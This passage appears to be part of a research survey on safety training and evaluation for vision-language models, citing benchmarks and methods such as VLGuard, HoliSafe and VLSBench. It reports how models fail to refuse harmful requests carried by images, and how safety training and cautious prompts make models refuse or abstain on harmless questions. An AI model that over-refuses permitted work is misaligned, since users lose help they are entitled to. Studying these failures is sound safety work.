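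Part of the effect may come from shorter vectors. In the original model, image tokens were more than 30 times further from text embeddings than text embeddings were from one another. Norms of 40 for image tokens and 1 for text embeddings would produce roughly this ratio. The penalty shrinks such long vectors first. A connector that only matched the norms would be a useful control.

### Safety training on text alone

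Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, asked whether a vision-language model needs safety examples with images at all. They froze the encoder and connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained its language model, through low-rank updates, to stop giving harmful answers. This is a form of unlearning, and its loss has three terms:

$$-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}}+\ell_{\text{refuse}}+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{new}}).$$

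Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the standard next-token loss for a harmful answer, and the minus sign makes training reduce the probability of that answer. The second term makes a refusal of the same request more probable. The third is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, computed on harmless prompts, that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

Unlearning with only text examples reduced the rate of harmful answers from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of image-text prompts and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. Accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs stayed at about 68%. Unlearning with images left higher rates of harmful answers, 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours on one GPU instead of 2.2. The harmful examples used for unlearning with images all came from one small dataset in a single format, which may explain the worse result. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of image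 prompts reduced the rates to 7.9% and 6.8%.

A later paper, *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also applied text unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, with less favourable results. The model gave safe responses to at least 95% of the prompts in three safety tests, but it scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet, where it tended to repeat itself. The loss function makes such a collapse possible. The gradient shrinks as training raises a token's probability $p$ towards 1, but when training lowers $p$, the loss $-\ln p$ grows without limit and the gradient doesn't shrink, so only the other two terms of the loss limit how far the model changes. Plain fine-tuning on text refusals avoided the collapse and made the model about as safe on the same safety tests.

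Training without images may have worked so well on tests with images because the text of the request usually revealed what was harmful in the picture, a problem that Hu and colleagues found and call visual safety information leakage. For example, one benchmark paired a picture about gambling with a request that mentioned an online gambling site. They had a safety classifier judge the examples in four benchmarks, first with the image and then from the text alone. In SafeBench, it judged 54.8% of the pairs harmful with the image, and 54.4% were also judged harmful from the text alone. The difference was below one percentage point in all four benchmarks. A model could therefore pass by refusing requests with harmful text, whatever the image showed.

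VLSBench is designed to remove this shortcut. It has 2,241 image-text pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the danger appears only when it is combined with the image. A response counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after fine-tuning on safety examples.

| Model | No added safety training | Text examples | Examples with images |
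|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that examples with images worked better in every model. But in Qwen2-VL, text examples alone produced 53.6 points of the 64.6-point improvement, which leakage can't easily explain. Safety training on text seems to transfer much better in some models than in others.

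VLSBench contains only harmful image-text pairs, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution in general. Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, whose questions are harmless, fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after training on text and to 30.3 after training with images.

### Safety examples that contain images

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* introduced VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Each of the 1,023 harmless images comes with one harmless and one harmful instruction, so whether the model should refuse depends on the instruction. Each of the 977 harmful images has a single instruction, and the answer explains what is wrong with the image. The data therefore don't train a model to answer harmless questions about harmful images.

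The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 72.6% of the harmful images in VLGuard's test set instead of refusing, and afterward it answered 0.2%. For harmful instructions about harmless images, the rate fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. In a separate experiment, they left out the training examples about privacy, and the model still learned to refuse harmful images in that category.

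Text-only safety data helped much less in the same set-up. The model still answered for 56.6% of the harmful images and 85.1% of the harmful instructions. The second figure is surprising because those instructions are harmful as text, and Hu and colleagues' text training worked well on such requests, so the choice of text examples evidently matters too.

VLGuard's near-perfect scores did not carry over to other tests. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that covers five combinations of image and text. Four are harmful, including one in which the image and text are each harmless but dangerous together. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models start from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

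| Image and text | LLaVA-1.5 | With VLGuard | With HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 78.6 | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmless image, harmful text | 75.9 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| Harmful image, harmless text | 70.9 | 63.7 | 22.3 |
| Harmful only in combination | 91.2 | 47.9 | 12.1 |
| Average | 79.1 | 39.9 | 8.8 |

Training on VLGuard helped most when the text was harmful and made little difference when only the image was harmful, even though almost a third of VLGuard's examples are about harmful images.

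Lee and colleagues trained the HoliSafe model on 10,215 safety examples and about 10,000 ordinary ones, for five epochs on eight GPUs. They updated the encoder, the connector and low-rank adapters in the language model. They also added a guard module, a small MLP that pools the image tokens after the last layer and predicts a category of harm. They added the module's loss to the next-token loss, which encourages the model to represent harmful content explicitly. If the image precedes the question, the causal mask keeps information about the question out of the module's input. The module can then classify the image, but the language model still has to determine whether the request is safe.

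HoliSafe training had little effect on general ability. The average on four general tests was 52.3 before training and 52.4 after, and the largest drop among the six trained models was 1.2 points. Refusals of harmless pairs fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. The HoliSafe model also gave safe responses to 69.8% of VLSBench. These results combine the effects of the broader data and the guard module, so they don't show how much the module contributed.

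A good HoliSafe score is weaker evidence of visual understanding than it seems. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) had 14 open models rate the risk of examples from six benchmarks, with and without the image. In the HoliSafe pairs they used, a safe and an unsafe request share the same picture, so only the wording can separate them. Without the image, the median AUC was still 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and seven of the models did better than they did with it.

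### Changes at run time

The simplest remedy is to add a safety instruction to the prompt. Hu and colleagues wrote one that raised the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's safe responses from 6.6% to 44.5% on 500 VLSBench examples. The instruction requires no training, but it applies to every request, including harmless ones.

**Adjusting activations.** Adding an image shifts the vectors inside the language model, and one can try to undo the shift. In its simplest form, the developer calculates the average difference $\delta$ between a layer's vectors with and without an image, using a set of safety examples, and subtracts part of it:

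$$h'=h-\alpha\,\delta.$$

CMRM, a method of this kind, lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 45.2% in Yang and colleagues' tests, about the same improvement as ReGap. Using both lowered it to 40.5%. But CMRM alone raised the unsafe rate on three of the seven test sets, by up to 3.8 points. An average shift measured on one collection of images may not fit another, and subtracting it may remove information about the picture. Such methods need access to the model's internal vectors, so developers who use a model through an ordinary text interface can't apply them.

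Another approach has the model write a description of the image and then answer from the description. The model then receives the content as ordinary vocabulary tokens, like those in safety training. Earlier models refused captions of harmful images far more often than the images themselves. This approach requires an extra generation for each image and loses any detail the description omits, including details needed to recognize harm or to answer a harmless question.

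The evidence for the approach is mixed. On 200 VLSBench examples, replacing the image with a caption raised the share of safe responses from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. With so few examples, both changes could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues compared Risk Awareness Injection with ECSO, a defence that uses image descriptions, but the ECSO results have the same suspicious fixed ratios as the other results.

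### Refusing harmless images

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures two failures, answering dangerous questions and refusing safe ones.

Fine-tuning on safety examples alone can make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was fine-tuned on VLGuard with no ordinary examples, it answered 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples brought the share back up to 80.8%, and adding 5,000 text-only examples instead brought it to 81.1%. In HoliSafe, increasing the number of ordinary examples from zero to 15,000 lowered the refusal rate on harmless image-text pairs from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.4% to 19.2%.

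Cautious instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models 2,000 questions from each of three ordinary image benchmarks. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. Without the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B always answered. With it, the model abstained on 32% of VQAv2, 28% of GQA and 56% of POPE. LLaVA-1.6-7B abstained on only 13%, 3% and 4%. (The paper's table labels the underlying numbers, such as 0.03, as percentages, but 0.03% of 2,000 questions is less than one question, so they must be fractions.)

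Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models had stopped using the image by corrupting it and measuring how much the logit of the first response token changed at each layer. The image still affected this logit when the models abstained. This doesn't prove that the right answer was available inside the model, because the decision to abstain may itself depend on the image. Stronger evidence is that the same models answered the same questions without the instruction. But those answers counted whether or not they were correct, so some abstentions may have replaced mistakes.

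### A test with matched requests

A useful test has to separate a failure to refuse from a failure to see, and from a habit of refusing. Barrios and Barrios give a good example of a situation where the image matters. A user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains, and the photograph shows either a rail yard from above or the view of someone standing on the track. The question is the same, but only the second photograph calls for a warning. A developer can build a test from such cases as follows:

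1. **Write each request in two forms.** The text form states the dangerous detail, and the image form shows it and keeps the wording neutral.
2. **Check for leakage.** Send the question from the image form without its image. If the model recognises the danger anyway, rewrite the question. A complaint that the image is missing doesn't count.
3. **Send both forms in separate conversations,** with the same settings. Also send the text form with a neutral image, because *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals depend on how an image is attached and on irrelevant properties of the image.
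4. **Ask for a description** of the image in another conversation, to check whether the model recognises the dangerous detail.
5. **Add harmless look-alikes.** Ask the same question about a similar image without the danger, and ask harmless questions about the dangerous image.
6. **Label the responses as refusals, warnings or full answers,** without showing the labeller which form each one came from.

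The harmless look-alikes should come from the same source as the harmful images. In the chat part of MSSBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe situations, most of the unsafe images are larger than the safe ones because the two groups came from different collections. Barrios and Barrios found that labeling as unsafe every image with a side longer than 640 pixels gave 82.3% accuracy. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better, at 88.4%.

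*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies the look-alike idea on a larger scale, with 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 variants that change the evidence of danger. A model that refuses both a harmful request and a variant without the danger may be reacting to the topic or a keyword.

When Barrios and Barrios asked Qwen3.5-2B to judge safety, it gave the dangerous scene a higher risk score than the safe one in 92% of 150 MSSBench pairs. When it answered the user's question instead, it warned about 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones. A model can therefore have information about a danger and still make little use of it in an ordinary answer.

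### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 200 matched pairs of harmful requests, a model refuses 190 of the text versions and 150 of the image versions.

| | Refused as image | Answered as image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused as text | 146 | 44 | 190 |
| Answered as text | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The refusal rates are 95% and 75%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Only the 48 pairs with different outcomes contribute to it. With $b=44$ pairs refused only as text, $c=4$ refused only as image and $n=200$ pairs in total, the gap and its standard error are

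$$\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{40}{200}=0.20,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{48-8}}{200}\approx 0.032.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 26 points.

An exact McNemar test, which Barrios and Barrios also use to compare models, gives the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance. If the form of the request made no difference, each of the 48 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 44 to 4 would be about 1.5 in a billion.

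This is strong evidence that the model refuses these requests less reliably when they are presented as images than as text. The interval covers only the chance variation from drawing 200 pairs. It would be too narrow if many pairs were rewordings of the same few requests, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of request. The gap would also be misleading if the developer had kept only requests that the model refused as text in an earlier trial, because that selection favours the text form.

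The gap also doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the model refused only the text version of 44 requests, and it correctly describes the dangerous detail in 36 of the matching images. Poor recognition could explain the other eight, but in the 36 the model seems to have recognised the detail and failed to act on it. Training on more safety examples with images would be a sensible next step for those 36. The result wouldn't show whether the connector or the language model was at fault, since both affect the answer. Measuring erosion would also require the original language model's refusal rate on the text requests.

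The 75% refusal rate on images also needs to be compared with the rate on harmless look-alikes. If the model refused 10 of 200 look-alikes, it would be distinguishing dangerous images from safe ones fairly well. If it refused 140, most of its 150 correct refusals could come from a general tendency to refuse images of that kind.
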